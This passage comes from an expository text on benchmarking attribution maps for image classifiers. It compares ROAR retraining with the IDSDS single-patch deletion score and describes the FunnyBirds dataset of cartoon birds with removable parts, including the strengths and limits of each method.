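ROAR would score the rectangle as a far better explanation than the scattered holes, although both masks are random. Wang and Wang found the opposite without retraining: scattered holes did more damage. A retrained network has learned to fill in scattered holes from the surrounding pixels, but it can't recover a whole bird covered by a rectangle. A speckled gradient map and a smooth Grad-CAM map could therefore swap ranks depending on whether the test includes retraining, even if neither describes the network better than the other.

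### One missing patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove the leak by choosing the holes without regard to the map or the image. Their in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, divides the photograph into a fixed grid and removes one patch at a time. For $P$ patches it is the average over all images of

$$\rho\bigl(\{A_m\}_{m=1}^{P},\ \{f(x) - f(x^{(m)})\}_{m=1}^{P}\bigr)$$

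where $A_m$ is the total attribution in patch $m$, $x^{(m)}$ is the photograph without that patch, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the map ranks the patches exactly as their removal does.

Before the test, they fine-tune the network on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing, so that the training and test images have the same kind of hole with the same filler. The position of the hole does not depend on the class, so the network cannot use it to infer the class. The same fine-tuned network can be used for all the attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

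The fine-tuning takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50. It raised accuracy on complete photographs from 76.1% to 76.9%, and accuracy with the most damaging patch missing from 41.9% to 54.0%. The procedure is meant to produce the second gain, but as a result the test evaluates maps of a network that handles missing patches differently from the original.

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods and found that networks designed to be explainable scored higher than standard ones. Signed attributions often scored higher than their absolute values, which contradicts earlier work. Rankings were similar with 16 and 64 patches per photograph.

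The score's weakness is that its standard of correctness is itself an occlusion map, so occlusion with the same grid and filler would score a perfect 1 by definition. In the earlier example of two equivalent headlights, removing a patch that covers only one does not change the model's output, so a Shapley map that credits both would score lower even though it is correct. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores combinations of patches, but argue that every explanation has to simplify the model and that no single degree of simplification is correct.

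### Scenes with a part truly missing

Computer graphics can remove part of an object without leaving a hole to fill. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of cartoon-like birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which the researchers chose 50 at random as species. To remove a beak, the program redraws the scene without it, showing whatever the beak had hidden.

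The 50,000 training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network in the test. The label for such a bird treats the missing part as unknown by giving equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. If three species match a bird without its beak, the network should learn to give each a probability of one third.

One of the tests compares the attribution inside each part with how much the class score falls when that part is missing. Like IDSDS, it treats the parts as if they worked separately, so it can miss a part that matters only when another is absent. Hesse and colleagues also test whether a map highlights a set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

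Since these tests need no filler, researchers could use them to compare maps made with black, blurred or generated filler without giving any of them an advantage. The results would apply to networks trained on simple drawings with five known parts. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. In ordinary photographs, however, the background can be a real clue to the class, and no one can redraw the scene with only the animal missing.
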